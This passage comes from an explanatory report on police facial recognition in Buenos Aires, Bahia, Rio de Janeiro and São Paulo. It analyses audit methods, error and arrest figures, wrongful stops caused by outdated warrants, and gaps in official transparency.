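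AgendAR describes three kinds of audit. The simplest, a black-box audit, looks only at inputs and outputs. An audit of data handling and privacy examines whose data the system holds, where the data came from and who used it. The most thorough audit separates the system into modules and tests each one. The table shows what each audit could find in the SRFP.

| Fault | Black-box audit | Audit of data handling | Module-by-module test |
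|---|---|---|---|
| More false alerts for one group | Yes, with enough test faces | Only if police record the outcome of every alert | Yes, and it may show the cause |
| Warrant with the wrong identity number | No | Only by checking the court's file | Shows whether the system catches such errors |
| Cancelled warrant still on the watch list | No | Yes | Shows why the update failed |
| Person loaded without a warrant | No | Yes | Shows whether staff can do it |
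| Entry deleted without a trace | No | Sometimes, from gaps in the numbering | Shows whether the system allows it |

A black-box audit is the most direct way to answer the appeal court's question about unequal impact. Testers would repeat the British trial on the city's own cameras, with volunteers from the groups they want to compare. But if the software wrongly flags one innocent passer-by in 10,000, as in the illustrative city, a test with 1,000 volunteers walking past ten times each would produce about one false alert, which is too few to compare men with women, let alone smaller groups. The testers would have to loosen the threshold or lengthen the list, as the British laboratory did, and then judge whether the differences would persist at the setting the police use.

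Even a well-run accuracy test would not have revealed that the ministry had loaded 8,045 to 15,459 people into the system who were not listed in CONARC. If a camera picks up one of these people and the system recognises them, the test counts a success, because the software has correctly matched a face it was given.

The court's expert found the improper entries by comparing the system's search table with CONARC, a basic step in auditing data handling. A complete access log would also have revealed them, along with who loaded each person, when, and on which court's order. Pomar told AgendAR that nobody monitored the traffic with RENAPER and that the system did not separate users' permissions. A later auditor can therefore establish that an entry was improper and still be unable to identify who made it.

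An auditor could also check whether the ministry deleted data as required. Resolution 398/2019 obliged it to destroy a person's data once the court order ended, according to Amnistía Internacional's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026). Under its agreement with RENAPER, the ministry also had to destroy the data it received once it no longer needed them, and to record the destruction in front of a RENAPER representative, according to the Ministerio Público Fiscal (2023), the public prosecution service. An auditor could compare those records with the registry's log of queries about some seven million people. If the records were missing, the ministry would have either kept data it should have destroyed or destroyed them without the required witness.

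Most of the documented wrongful stops in Buenos Aires came from record errors, which audits of data handling can miss. If a warrant has the wrong identity number, the error appears in both CONARC and the SRFP, so comparing the two does not reveal it. To find these errors, auditors would have to check a sample of warrants against the court files. This would be slow, but it would not require the software company's help.

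A module-by-module test would cover each step of the SRFP, from the morning update of the warrants to the alert on an operator's screen. Testers could introduce a deliberate error at each step and see what happened. For example, they could cancel a test warrant in the morning and check in the evening whether the system was still searching for that person. Officials had told Judge Gallardo that nobody could be added by hand, and testers might have settled the question in an afternoon by trying it.

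This kind of test shows what a system allows, but not what people have done with it, so it cannot replace the logs. It also costs the most and depends most on the developer's cooperation. But testers could leave the face-matching engine unopened and still examine everything around it, where most of the known faults were. A black-box test of the engine, together with an audit of the data and a sample of court files, would have covered most of the items in the table without anyone seeing the source code.

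### The City's proposals and the February 2024 order

The parties met in court in February 2024 to settle the conditions for a restart. Biometric Update's account implies that the City's side favoured a black-box audit. The argument for this kind of test is that it is standard in the industry, shows whether the system works, and avoids a fight with the developer over trade secrets. Officials also argued that the SRFP had helped the police fight crime. The fugitives it had found included people accused of homicide, robbery and sexual crimes, so a long dispute over the audit method could hinder police work.

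Pomar accepted that a black-box test would help to show whether the system worked, but considered it inadequate for a critical technology used by the state. That objection is weak when applied to unequal error rates, because black-box tests are best at counting errors by group. It is much stronger when applied to the harm the court had already found, because the City could have passed an accuracy test and restarted a system that still searched for people without warrants.

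The security ministry also proposed switching the system on and auditing it in operation. There is a good technical argument for this, since laboratory results are a poor guide to performance in crowded stations, with poor light and tired operators. According to Beatriz Busaniche, president of the digital rights group Fundación Vía Libre and a participant in the hearing, the proposal failed because the City may not use the system until it meets the legal requirements for control mechanisms. The proposal also had a practical problem, because during the audit the police would have stopped passers-by based on alerts whose reliability nobody had yet established.

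The British tests suggest a compromise in which the watch list contains only volunteers and the police act on no alerts. This would test the system in realistic conditions without wrongful stops. But the cameras would still scan everyone else who walked past, so the City would need the court's permission and a rule for deleting those face scans immediately.

The court left the suspension in place and set no date for lifting it. It told the City, ODIA, CELS and Vía Libre to agree on an institutional framework, a budget and a clear method for the audit. "The big problem is who does the audit and how," Busaniche said. The University of La Plata had earlier agreed to audit the SRFP, but had produced no final report by the time of Liberatori's ruling.

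The order also called for agreement between parties that had little reason to agree. The City stood to gain from the lightest test that would satisfy the judge. The claimants had the suspension they wanted for as long as the talks went on, and no audit result could settle CELS's disagreement with the City, because CELS objected to mass scanning itself as well as to the lack of an audit. CELS belongs to the International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations (INCLO), whose principles in *Ojo con la Vigilancia* (2025) set minimum standards for limiting the harm from police facial recognition but expressly do not endorse its use. About twenty months after the hearing, Danaide still said it could not provide information about the software.

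### The 2026 decision

On 6 October 2026, AgendAR reported that the suspension had been lifted on condition that the system can be audited. The decision also bars the contractor from training its own AI systems on footage from the city's cameras. AgendAR does not name the court or date the decision, and its account draws on an interview with Pomar, whose organisation brought the case. Amnistía Internacional still described the SRFP as suspended in its August 2026 report, so the decision probably dates from between August and early October. It could be a few months older, because Amnistía Internacional had last consulted many of its sources in March.

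AgendAR does not report that the cameras are searching for faces again. The parties were still discussing which type of audit to carry out, so a restart by early October seems unlikely. Whether the City can restart the system before an audit depends on the exact wording of the condition. If the City has to pass an audit first, the SRFP is still off in practice and the claimants have won the 2024 argument. If the system only has to be open to an audit, the City could switch it on and have it examined later, which is close to what the ministry had proposed.

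The City also wants to switch to a supplier that AgendAR describes as more transparent. It may already have hired the US company Clearview, although Amnistía Internacional records a Clearview licence as a purchase by the national security ministry. Under the City's plan, judges would request each upload to the watch list, and the system would no longer copy CONARC automatically. AgendAR presents this as the City's intention, not as a condition set by the court.

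Uploading entries at a judge's request would fix some of the old faults. Each entry would be tied to a named judge, which would make an unauthorised search much easier to spot. The list would probably also be shorter, and with most software a shorter list produces fewer false alerts. But a judge's request can contain the same wrong identity number as a warrant in CONARC, and somebody would still have to remove the entry when the case ended. With a new supplier, an accuracy test of the old software would also not show how accurate its replacement is.

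The ban on training is hard to check because neither a black-box test nor the watch list would show whether the company had copied footage to its own servers. Auditors would need a record of all data leaving the city's network and a way to inspect what the company did with any it received.

### What a contract has to secure in advance

Brodersen reports that several Argentine provinces are expanding similar systems while the capital's has stood idle, so other governments may soon face the same problem. A government has the most influence over a supplier before it signs a contract. After that, as Danaide's answer showed, it may find that it has paid only for the use of the system.

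The contract first has to give an independent auditor access to a working copy of the software, with the right to change the threshold, see the raw scores and publish the results. It should require a new test after each major update, since an audit of one version is poor evidence about the next. The auditor also needs to know where the cameras are, because accuracy varies by location. Amnistía Internacional, which filed information requests for the camera locations, says the City refused to disclose them, citing public security. The City could disclose them to an auditor in confidence.

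A system has to keep logs from the first day, because nobody can reconstruct them afterwards. For the SRFP, the logs would have to record who added or removed each face, the court order behind it, every query to RENAPER with its purpose, and what happened after every alert. Daily copies of the warrant list would let an auditor check whether a person was under a valid warrant on the day the cameras searched for them, which the court could not do in 2022. Neither the supplier nor the police should be able to edit these records, and each user account should belong to one named person.

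Test data take time and money to assemble. The City would need volunteers from the groups it wants to compare, their consent to the use of their photographs, and a budget that does not require the parties to agree during the lawsuit. Using RENAPER's photographs would be cheaper, but it would mean running millions of people's faces through the system to test whether it treats them fairly.

Finally, the contract has to name a party that is able and obliged to answer technical questions, in court if necessary. That party has to be the developer, or a reseller that has secured the same obligations from the developer in writing.

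## Bahia, Rio de Janeiro and Sergipe: what outside researchers counted

Researchers in Brazil have had to judge police facial recognition from the outside, by counting what they could find in newspapers, official gazettes and replies to information requests. They had no court-ordered seizure of data like the one that exposed the Buenos Aires system. *Avaliação do “Vídeo-Polícia”* (Santos Filho, 2024), a master's dissertation that evaluates Bahia's program, reports that the few lawsuits against the police system there ended in the state's favour.

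### The first cameras and the federal money

In 2018 Bahia's security department began searching crowds for people with open arrest warrants. The searches led to a first arrest in March 2019, when police at Carnival in Salvador, the state capital, caught a man wanted for homicide who was dressed as a woman. Barbosa (2019), the state's security secretary, presented the arrest to Brazil's lower house of Congress as a success. Rio de Janeiro began its own pilot in Copacabana during Carnival that year and later added the Maracanã stadium and Santos Dumont airport, according to *Reconhecimento Facial* (Ferreira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), whose four authors are officers of Rio's military police, the state's uniformed force.

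Federal support followed in October 2019, when Sérgio Moro, then justice minister, signed Portaria 793. The ordinance, which governs spending from the National Public Security Fund, made video surveillance with facial recognition eligible for grants. *Dispersão da tecnologia de reconhecimento facial no âmbito da segurança pública brasileira* (Pereira, 2025) treats the ordinance as the start of the technology's spread across the country.

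Bahia told Santos Filho that it had paid for its system entirely from state funds. In 2021 it agreed to spend R$665 million (US$131 million) on extending the system to Salvador and 77 other cities, according to Biometric Update's *Brazil’s Bahia State contracts $131M facial recognition system to tackle criminality*. Pereira also describes Bonópolis, a town of 4,500 people in Goiás state where fewer than 40% of homes have basic sanitation. The town got its cameras through a federal deputy's budget amendments.

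### Counting projects and arrests

The main outside record of this growth comes from O Panóptico, a monitoring project of the research centre CESeC. Its staff search news sites, official gazettes, government transparency portals and social media, and file information requests. According to O Panóptico's *Metodologia de Monitoramento*, they enter each project in a database, check it, and record whether it is under study, out to tender, in testing, in use, finished or in litigation. They do not include shops or banks.

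In December 2023 CESeC counted at least 165 projects (Abdala, 2023, *Over 47 mi may be under facial recognition surveillance in Brazil*). An undated report by Rápido no Ar, probably from the following months, gives at least 195. *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (Carmo, 2025) reports 337 active projects by 2025. In September 2025 CESeC's coordinator, Pablo Nunes, told the lower house there were 442, but that figure may include projects no longer running (Nunes, in *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*). Some of the increase may be due to better searching.

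Nunes also put the number of Brazilians potentially under surveillance at 87 million. O Panóptico gets such figures by adding up the populations of all municipalities with cameras in public places, so a city adds the same number of people whether it has ten cameras or a thousand. The figure measures how many people live where police have the technology, not how many faces the cameras have scanned.

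The arrest counts began with the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a network of research groups that includes CESeC. From June to October 2019, local teams in five states checked dozens of news outlets a day, as well as social media accounts and message groups, according to Fonte Segura's *Letalidade da polícia do Rio é 10 vezes maior que a de Pernambuco* (2022). The network found 151 arrests made through facial recognition between March and October 2019. Bahia accounted for 51.7% and Rio for 37.1%, with the rest in Santa Catarina and Paraíba, the news site Brasil de Fato reported. The count later rose to 184 for all of 2019 and 509 for 2019 to 2022.

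Nunes told Rápido no Ar that the real number was much higher than his team could track, and Bahia's official totals support this. The state reported 1,723 arrests from the launch to mid-2024, including 678 in 2023 and 464 in the first half of 2024, according to Santos and Veiga (2024). The other 581 arrests took place by the end of 2022, more than the researchers had found in the entire country.

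Wrongful stops are probably even harder to find this way. Police have a reason to announce an arrest, but a wrongful stop usually becomes news only if the person stopped complains in public.

Bahia later announced that it had passed 900 arrests in 2024, which brought the total since the launch to about 2,160. The state used 1,346 facial recognition cameras at Carnival in 2026, according to SSP-BA's *Esquema de Segurança Carnaval 2026* (2026).

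### What the racial breakdown shows

The best-known finding from these counts is that more than 90% of the people arrested in 2019 were Black. The exact figure for the first 151 arrests was 90.5%, but it covers only cases in which a news report mentioned the person's race or showed a picture, according to a 2019 opinion article in Brasil de Fato. The article does not give the number of such cases, but there must have been at least 21, because no smaller group can produce a percentage that rounds to 90.5%.

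The missing cases could change the result a great deal. If the researchers knew the race of 74 people, of whom 67 were Black, the share among all 151 could be anywhere from 44% to 95%, depending on the other 77. The true figure is unlikely to be at the low end, but the known cases are not a random sample, because journalists and police press offices chose whose pictures to publish.

Whether 90.5% is high depends on what it is compared with. It is well above the Black share of Brazil's prisoners in 2019, which was roughly two-thirds. But over half of the arrests took place in Bahia, where about four-fifths of all residents are Black. The best comparison would be with the people on the watch list, which Bahia draws from the BNMP, the national database of arrest warrants run by the National Council of Justice.

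Even a complete count of arrests could not show that the software makes more mistakes with Black faces. If judges issue most warrants against Black people, flawless software will still lead police to arrest mostly Black people. Where cameras are placed and whom officers decide to pursue also affect who is arrested. Testing the software for bias requires the number of false alerts for each group and the number of people in that group who passed the cameras. The count is still good evidence of who bears the program's consequences, which was the researchers' main concern.

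Nunes told Rápido no Ar that those arrested were mainly young Black people accused of non-violent offences, especially drug offences. The published data only partly support this. The average age was 35, and robbery, which under Brazilian law involves force or threats, accounted for 24% of the arrests, the same share as drug trafficking.

### Alerts at Bahia's festivals

Festivals provide some of the few figures that include alerts as well as arrests. Barbosa reported 152 positive alerts at Salvador's 2019 Carnival. Police took in 32 people and arrested one of them.

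At the Micareta, a street festival in the Bahian city of Feira de Santana, the cameras captured more than 1.3 million faces that year and produced 903 alerts. Police carried out 18 warrants and arrested 15 people. The 2019 article in Brasil de Fato concludes that more than 96% of the alerts led to nothing. That figure seems to come from adding the warrants to the arrests, although the 15 people were presumably arrested on those 18 warrants. If only the 15 arrests are counted, more than 98% of the alerts led to nothing.

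As in Buenos Aires, an alert that led to no arrest may still have been correct. The system produced one alert for every 1,440 faces, so it would have met the British guideline of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 passers-by even if every alert without an arrest had been false.

Santos Filho writes that Bahia's system had led to 1,516 arrests "without errors". That claim can only apply to people who were arrested and kept in custody, not to anyone police stopped and then released. Pereira cites a 2019 television report about a teenager in Salvador's metro. Police mistook him for a drug dealer in camera images and took him from the metro to a police station. His mother said he was afraid to take the bus or go to school afterwards.

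### Wrongful stops in Rio and Sergipe

*Do Legado Olímpico ao Panóptico Carioca* (Lima, 2021) reports that the system in Rio's 2019 pilot matched a woman in Copacabana to someone listed as a fugitive who was already in prison. The alert was false, and the list was also out of date, since police had no need to search for a prisoner. Removing the entry would have prevented that match. The pilot ran with the telecoms company Oi and the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. Rio now uses software from NtechLab, also the reported supplier in Buenos Aires, so the pilot's errors are weak evidence about the current system.

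A later stop near Bonsucesso station in Rio shows how long a false alert can go uncorrected, even when officers could compare the person's face with the photograph from the start. Officers put a man named Natan in a patrol car and made several phone calls. After they let him out, he began filming and posted the video online, and a lawyer friend advised him remotely. The officers eventually showed him the photograph that had led to the stop, of a man with a head injury, apparently taken inside a police station. Natan told them it was someone else, and after a tense exchange they agreed. When he asked why they had come straight to him, they pointed to a camera across from the station, Brasil de Fato reported.

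The stop with the largest reported effect happened in Aracaju, the capital of Sergipe, a small state north of Bahia. In 2024, police at a stadium there stopped a personal trainer because of a mistaken facial recognition match, and the state reportedly suspended its use of the technology afterwards. His case is among the 24 failures that CESeC had collected by April 2025, according to O Jacaré.

If so, one publicised mistake achieved what years of counting in Bahia and Rio had not. But oversight of this kind is unreliable because it depends on a victim who is able and willing to attract attention. A government also cannot learn from a single case whether its system makes such a mistake once a year or at every match.

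### Asking the police for the missing numbers

In 2024 CESeC and Lapin, a Brazilian research group on internet policy, tested how much the authorities would disclose. Their study, *Vigilância por lentes opacas* ("Surveillance through opaque lenses"), covered 50 projects across all five regions of Brazil. It measured active transparency (what an agency publishes unprompted) and passive transparency (what it releases on request), then combined the results into an index and ranked the projects.

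The ranking showed consistently low transparency, according to Biometric Update's *Brazilian groups call for ban on facial recognition*. More than 70% of the projects did not disclose how the authorities had acquired the technology, and about 80% had no impact report. About 80% of the agencies did not provide the number of people arrested, and most provided no information on false alerts, which some called confidential.

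An index like this measures disclosure, not performance, so how open a police force is doesn't show how accurate its software is. An agency may also have written an impact assessment without publishing it. But the researchers point out that the replies left it unclear whether figures on errors existed. A force that does not record its false alerts cannot know whether its system is improving. Brazil's data protection law does little to make police record or disclose errors, because it largely exempts public security.

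Bahia was among the minority that gave arrest figures, reporting 1,750 people arrested in six years. The study found that more than half of these arrests were for minor offences such as theft and unpaid child support. That conflicts with the security department's statement to Santos Filho in April 2024 that homicide made up more than 21% of arrests and robbery more than 30%. The difference may be due to classification or translation, since Portuguese has separate words for theft with and without violence, and Biometric Update reports the study in English. A published table of arrests by offence would resolve the discrepancy.

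Bahia has since put more of its procedure in writing. A December 2024 ordinance requires a yearly review of the facial recognition procedure (Governo da Bahia (2024)). Cases that the rules do not cover go to a management committee within the state's own security system.

### The police's own evaluation

The most useful figures on errors come from the police. Ferreira and colleagues obtained the outcome of each of the 1,312 alerts that Rio's system raised in the city centre in 2024 to assess how much facial recognition helps catch fugitives and what the force could improve. They also watched operators at work and interviewed managers to find out why so many alerts produced no result.

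| Outcome of the alert | Number | Share of alerts | Share of people stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers did not find the person | 753 | 57.4% | – |
| Arrested on a warrant | 248 | 18.9% | 49.5% |
| Stopped, but no warrant found | 139 | 10.6% | 27.7% |
| Stopped, but the wrong person | 106 | 8.1% | 21.2% |
| System fault or missing image | 58 | 4.4% | – |
| Wanted, but released under election rules | 8 | 0.6% | 1.6% |

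Major Agdan Fernandes told a hearing in Rio's state assembly in 2024 that the force's false alert rate was 9% to 10%, Brasil de Fato reported. The 8.1% in the table is close to that, but it is the number of known mistakes divided by all alerts, including the 753 for people whom officers never found and whose identities nobody checked. Of the 501 people whom officers did stop, 21.2% were the wrong person. If the rate was the same among those never found, the system raised about 265 false alerts in the city centre, including the 106 known mistakes.

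The officers said the software had correctly identified the 139 people for whom a database check found no open warrant. These cases look like record errors, and as in Buenos Aires, they outnumber the known false alerts. Some of the 139 may have been wanted in other states, whose warrants Rio's military police cannot see. Ferreira and colleagues recommend updating and merging the databases, which would help far more than new face-matching software.

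They also argue that releasing a wrongly identified person cancels out any violation of rights. In April 2024, the system wrongly identified Daiane de Souza Melo as a fugitive while she was attending a conference on racial equality in central Rio. She coordinates racial equality policy for the city of Nova Iguaçu. Given the place and date, she is probably one of the 106.

When asked at the hearing how many of the people wrongly identified were Black, Fernandes said the force had no such data because race is self-declared. But the database that Ferreira and colleagues used has a field called *heteroatribuição*, the usual Brazilian term for race as recorded by an observer. If the field contains what its name suggests, the force could have published a racial breakdown of its false alerts. That breakdown would have been much better evidence about bias than the arrests collected from newspapers,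 though a full test would also need the racial make-up of the crowds.

### Is facial recognition 309 times better?

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that facial recognition is 309 times as effective as traditional stops at catching fugitives. About one in two people stopped after an alert went to jail. They compare this rate with that of Segurança Presente, a neighbourhood patrol program whose officers made 53,218 stops in the same area and carried out 86 warrants, or one for every 618 people. The figure of 309 comes from dividing 618 by 2.

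Facial recognition led to about one fruitless stop for every arrest, compared with more than 600 for the patrols, so people who worry about arbitrary police stops have some reason to prefer the cameras.

But the ratio compares two different activities. Patrol officers stop people for many reasons, such as looking for weapons or drugs, and most of these stops are not attempts to find fugitives. Camera operators send officers only after people the software has already matched to a list of fugitives. The calculation also leaves out alerts that led to no stop. Counting arrests per alert reduces the cameras' advantage to about 117 times, and counting arrests per face scanned would make the cameras look far worse than the patrols.

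The choice of area probably improved the results too. The officers studied the city centre because it had the most alerts, 41.7% of Rio's 3,145, but they note that its results stood out from every other area's. A manager there credited motivated officers and daily briefings about the alerts. Other districts with the same cameras may do considerably worse.

It is more useful to estimate how many extra fugitives the police caught. They carried out 699 warrants in the area in 2024, the most in the series, and 248 of them came from facial recognition. The other 451 are close to the yearly average of 454.5 for 2012 to 2015, but well below the average of 603 for 2016 to 2019. If the police would otherwise have returned to the 2016–2019 level, the cameras added about 96 arrests, and the other 152 people would have been caught anyway. The cameras added all 248 if the police would have made only 451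 arrests without them. Ferreira and colleagues say one year of data is too little to measure the effect.

Of the 248 people arrested, 148 were wanted for unpaid child support, 42 for robbery, 10 for homicide and 3 for femicide. Child support matters to the families who are owed it, but a government that buys cameras to fight violent crime should know that most of the arrests were for not paying it.

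Fernandes reported 330 arrests across all of Rio between the system's start on 31 December 2023 and the 2024 hearing. This is the latest citywide total, but it is out of date. Expresso Carioca's *Uso do reconhecimento facial preocupa entidades* reports that the force had 137 cameras at the time and that transport companies later gave it access to more than 1,000 others.

### Whether crime fell

Thalita Lima, who coordinates O Panóptico, told Expresso Carioca that a study by the project found no significant change in street robbery or violent attacks on life in Bahia between 2019 and 2022. Another O Panóptico study found that crime rose during Rio's 2019 pilot.

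These findings weaken any claim of dramatic success, but they do not show that the cameras had no effect. In Bahia, the pandemic kept people off the streets for part of the period, and crime might have risen further without the cameras. Crime might also have risen further in Rio without them, and they are unlikely to have caused the increase there.

The telecommunications office of Bahia's security department told Santos Filho that facial recognition has no direct effect on crime rates and is one tool among many. The department also points to surveys at Carnival in which visitors reported feeling safe. Those answers reflect the thousands of police officers on the streets as much as the cameras, and they don't measure whether visitors were actually safe.

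Bahia had a good opportunity to test whether the cameras affected robbery. Under the 2021 contract, the state planned to install the system in its 39 largest cities that year and in another 39 the next. For some months, the first group would have cameras while the second was still waiting. Researchers could have compared how robbery changed in the two groups, ideally using the smaller cities in the first and the larger ones in the second, since those would be most alike. The comparison would have been stronger, at almost no extra cost, if the state had randomly chosen which cities of similar size got the system first. Researchers might still be able to run a rougher version of this test using the installation dates and monthly crime figures.

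## São Paulo: what the city's own reports on Smart Sampa show

São Paulo's city government publishes many of the figures that researchers in Bahia and Rio de Janeiro had to collect from newspapers or request from the police. Its program, Smart Sampa, is Latin America's largest facial recognition system, according to AFP's *Sao Paulo AI policing nabs criminals, and a few innocents* (2026). The city has issued two reports on what happened to the people whom officers stopped after an alert. The second, Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Segundo Relatório de Transparência*, covers 22 May to 22 November 2025.

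In 2023 a court suspended the tender for the program over concerns about racial bias and data protection, but a higher court reversed the suspension and the city went ahead. The system did not exist yet, so both courts had to rely on predictions. The city now has data that could settle part of the dispute, but it has published little that is relevant to racial bias.

By September 2025 Smart Sampa had 40,000 cameras, nearly twice as many as in November 2024. The city installed half of them. The rest belong to businesses, apartment blocks and homes whose owners connected them to the city's monitoring centre. The city has also put 100 cameras on police motorcycles and begun connecting buses. In June 2026 it presented a helicopter with a facial recognition camera (Farias, 2026, *Prefeitura de SP lança helicóptero com câmera para reconhecimento facial*). Results from fixed cameras are poor evidence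 of how well cameras on motorcycles or a helicopter work.

### From an alert to the police station

The watch list holds the state security department's photographs of wanted people. When a face in the video is at least 92% similar to one of these photographs, an operator from the Guarda Civil Metropolitana, the municipal guard, receives an alert. The operator compares the two images, watches the video and checks that the warrant is active in the BNMP, the national warrant database. The city says a person checks every alert this way.

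If everything agrees, the guard sends a patrol. The officers compare the person with the photograph and ask for documents. They take the person to a police station if the match seems right or if they cannot establish the person's identity on the street. The police there can check fingerprints and read the court file before arresting or releasing the person.

The operator's check of the BNMP cannot catch a cancelled warrant that is still marked as active there. In Buenos Aires, officers called the court before deciding what to do. In São Paulo, people with a cancelled warrant can avoid being taken to the station if they are carrying a release order or another court document that proves the cancellation, according to the city's first report, Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Relatório de Transparência*. Few people are likely to carry such papers routinely.

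### What happened to the people stopped

The table compares the two reports. The percentages are shares of all the people stopped in each period.

| | 21 Nov 2024 – 21 May 2025 | 22 May – 22 Nov 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People stopped | 1,246 | 1,334 |
| Arrested on a warrant | 1,153 (92.5%) | 1,198 (89.8%) |
| Released on the spot | 11 (0.9%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Released at the station: warrant no longer valid | 53 (4.3%) | 88 (6.6%) |
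| Released at the station: registry error | 6 (0.5%) | 5 (0.4%) |
| Released at the station: face mismatch | 23 (1.8%) | 36 (2.7%) |
| Faces on the watch list | about 80,000 | 172,000 |

In the second period, police stopped and then released 136 people, about 10% of the total. All but seven had to go to a police station first, so the check on the street did little to shorten mistaken stops.

As in Buenos Aires and Rio, most of the known mistakes were record errors. Invalid warrants and registry errors led to 93 of the 129 releases at the station, and face mismatches led to the other 36. Registry errors and face mismatches overlap, because the city lists poor reference photographs as a cause of both. Other causes of mismatches include missing identity documents, identical twins and siblings, and strangers who look alike.

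These results are much better than Rio's. In the centre of Rio, almost half of the people stopped after an alert were misidentified or had no open warrant. Seven releases on the spot in six months is a very low number for São Paulo's network of 40,000 cameras. The city may have a stricter threshold or more careful operators, but it may also count fewer of its mistakes. Under the guard's written procedure, when officers find they have stopped the wrong person, an operator makes a note and closes the record. The city does not make clear whether its total includes all of these stops.

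#### Warrants that should have been cancelled

Half of the 88 invalid warrants were for unpaid child support. A judge in Brazil can jail a debtor to force payment, but has to withdraw the order once the debt is paid. The city put 595 of its 1,198 arrests in a category called "other", nearly all of which were for child support, according to a critical study cited by AFP. If that is right, about 7% of the people stopped over child support had an invalid warrant, roughly the same share as among everyone else stopped. The delay in cancelling warrants therefore seems to affect the whole database.

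The São Paulo city government argues that the police must take these people to the station so that they can ask for the BNMP to be corrected. This means that innocent people are detained as part of maintaining a database. The police discovered the mistakes by reading the court files. If operators or the courts had been able to check those files before a patrol went out, at least for old warrants and child-support cases, many of these people would not have been stopped. The city also does not say how many of the 88 entries were later corrected. In Buenos Aires, some false entries stayed in the database for months after a wrongful stop.

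### The claim that nobody was arrested by mistake

Over the two periods covered by the reports, officers took 59 people to a station because of a face mismatch, and those people could not leave until the police had established who they were. The city states in both reports that nobody was arrested because of an error in facial recognition. This is true only if an arrest begins when the police formally register it at the station.

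AFP reported that an 80-year-old retired man spent hours under arrest in December 2025 because Smart Sampa had confused him with a rapist. His case falls just after the second report's period, so it is not among the 59. AFP also reported that armed police had entered a mental health centre during a therapy session the month before and handcuffed a patient. They released the patient after hours at the station because the warrant was no longer valid. The city's security secretary, Orlando Morando, told AFP, "No one remained imprisoned by mistake: the people were released."

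One case suggests that the reports also miss some of the more serious mistakes. *Smart Sampa samba em seus erros* (Miguel, 2026), a column based on reporting by the news site Núcleo Jornalismo, describes how officers arrested a man at a public health clinic on a warrant from 2018. The warrant was still active in the database, although he was already serving his sentence under an open regime, the least restrictive kind in Brazil. Nobody noticed the error until he appeared before a judge at a custody hearing the next day.

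Miguel places this man among the people released over invalid warrants. But the city defines that group as people the police released at the station, and he was held until the hearing. By that definition he was arrested on an active warrant, so the city may have counted him as a success. The reports do not show how many of the 2,351 people arrested over the year were released by a judge soon afterwards. Courts hold these hearings routinely, so the city could ask them for the number.

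The city celebrated this arrest on its YouTube channel. The man was applying for a job as a driver at the time, and colleagues saw the video. State lawyers blamed the out-of-date BNMP and argued that the officers had only acted on Smart Sampa's alert. The state's highest court nevertheless held the state liable and awarded him R$5,000. According to Miguel, the court treated the public exposure as serious but played down the time he spent in custody. The ruling establishes that authorities remain liable when they act on an error in a national database, which is close to what Judge Liberatori held in Buenos Aires. But a payment of this size gives them little financial reason to check warrants more carefully.

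### Whether the stricter threshold helped

The city presents the rise in the similarity threshold from 90% to 92% as a major improvement, and in its second report it describes the change as introduced after the first report. But in the first report it dates the change to early February 2025, about eleven weeks into the first period. That period therefore includes both thresholds, so comparing it with the second period is not a comparison of the old threshold with the new one.

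A chart in the first report is more useful because it divides that period's 23 face mismatches into 17 and 6, apparently before and after the threshold rose from 90% to 92%. That would be a fall from about seven a month to fewer than two. A stricter threshold should produce a large fall, though six cases are too few to measure it precisely. The city also stopped using databases other than the BNMP to check alerts, which may have contributed.

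The improvement did not last. In the second period there were six mismatches a month, almost as many as before the change, even though the threshold was 92% throughout. The watch list had more than doubled and the number of cameras had nearly doubled. If the new cameras captured as many people as the old ones, and the software compared each passer-by with every face on the list, these two increases would produce about four times as many false alerts. The recorded mismatches rose about three and a half times. The city names the longer list as one reason for the rise.

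When the city added 92,000 faces, it needed a new test or a stricter setting to keep the number of mismatches down. It has published nothing showing how many more wanted people a stricter setting would miss.

The threshold cannot explain the rise in invalid warrants from 4.3% to 6.6% of stops, because in those cases the software had recognised the right person. A difference of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. The warrants for people added to the list may have been older or less reliable, which the city could check by comparing the new entries with the original ones.

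It is also unclear which threshold the operators were using. The written procedure attached to the first report, approved on 20 May 2025, still sets the threshold for acting on alerts for wanted people at 90%, and lists failing to observe that percentage as a possible error. The software may already have been set to 92% and the document out of date, but an auditor would need a log of the settings to be sure.

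### What the city does not publish

The reports count only the people officers stopped, which leaves out most of what the software did. The city does not publish the number of faces scanned, the number of alerts, or how many alerts the operators rejected. The published figures would be the same whether the software raised 2,000 alerts in those six months or 200,000. These figures measure the combined work of the software, the operators and the officers. If good operators are making up for poor software, the results could quickly get worse when the operators are tired or have more alerts to review.

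The city probably has much of this information. The procedure requires operators to make a note in the dispatch system when they reject an alert because the warrant is invalid or the data do not match. They must also record when a patrol fails to find the person, the most common outcome in central Rio.

The city also publishes no figure for missed matches. The 1,198 people arrested are 0.7% of the faces on the watch list, but many of the others may never have passed a camera, so this percentage is not a detection rate. A data protection impact assessment attached to the first report includes a commitment to test facial recognition accuracy regularly, but neither report gives results from such tests.

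That assessment has other weaknesses. It is dated 10 March 2025, more than a year after the city began using facial recognition to look for missing people, although an earlier version may exist. Its signature block is that of the contractor, Consórcio Smart City SP, which earns money from the system and so is not in a good position to judge whether the risks are acceptable.

#### Race

The second report leaves race blank for 592 of the 1,198 people arrested, or 49%. Of the 606 people whose race was recorded, 354, or 58%, were Black or brown, compared with a little over 40% of the city's residents. Depending on the missing cases, the share among everyone arrested could be between 30% and 79%. Even a complete figure would not show whether the software is biased, which was also true of the arrests that researchers counted in 2019.

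The face mismatches would be better evidence, but the data on them are even poorer, with race missing for 27 of the 36 people. The city says the warrants in those cases did not include the information, which suggests that it takes race from the warrant. The other nine entries may therefore describe the wanted person rather than the person officers took to the station.

The city told AFP that the justice system is responsible for the missing data. Morando added that "we do not arrest people based on color". Courts fill in the warrants, but the police identify everyone who arrives at a station and could ask them how they describe their race. Asking this in a few dozen mismatches a year would take little work.

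#### Where the mismatches happened

The city does publish which police station handled each case, and the differences between stations need explaining. Four stations in the east of the city (Ponte Rasa, São Mateus, Parque do Carmo and Vila Jacuí) handled 16 of the 36 face mismatches but only 197 of the 1,198 arrests. Bom Retiro, in the centre, handled one mismatch and 117 arrests.

The numbers are small, and a pattern found by searching a table is weaker evidence than one predicted in advance. Still, the pattern may result from badly placed cameras, poor lighting or patrols that are quicker to take people in. The city could check by reviewing the images from those 16 cases.

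### The results the city points to

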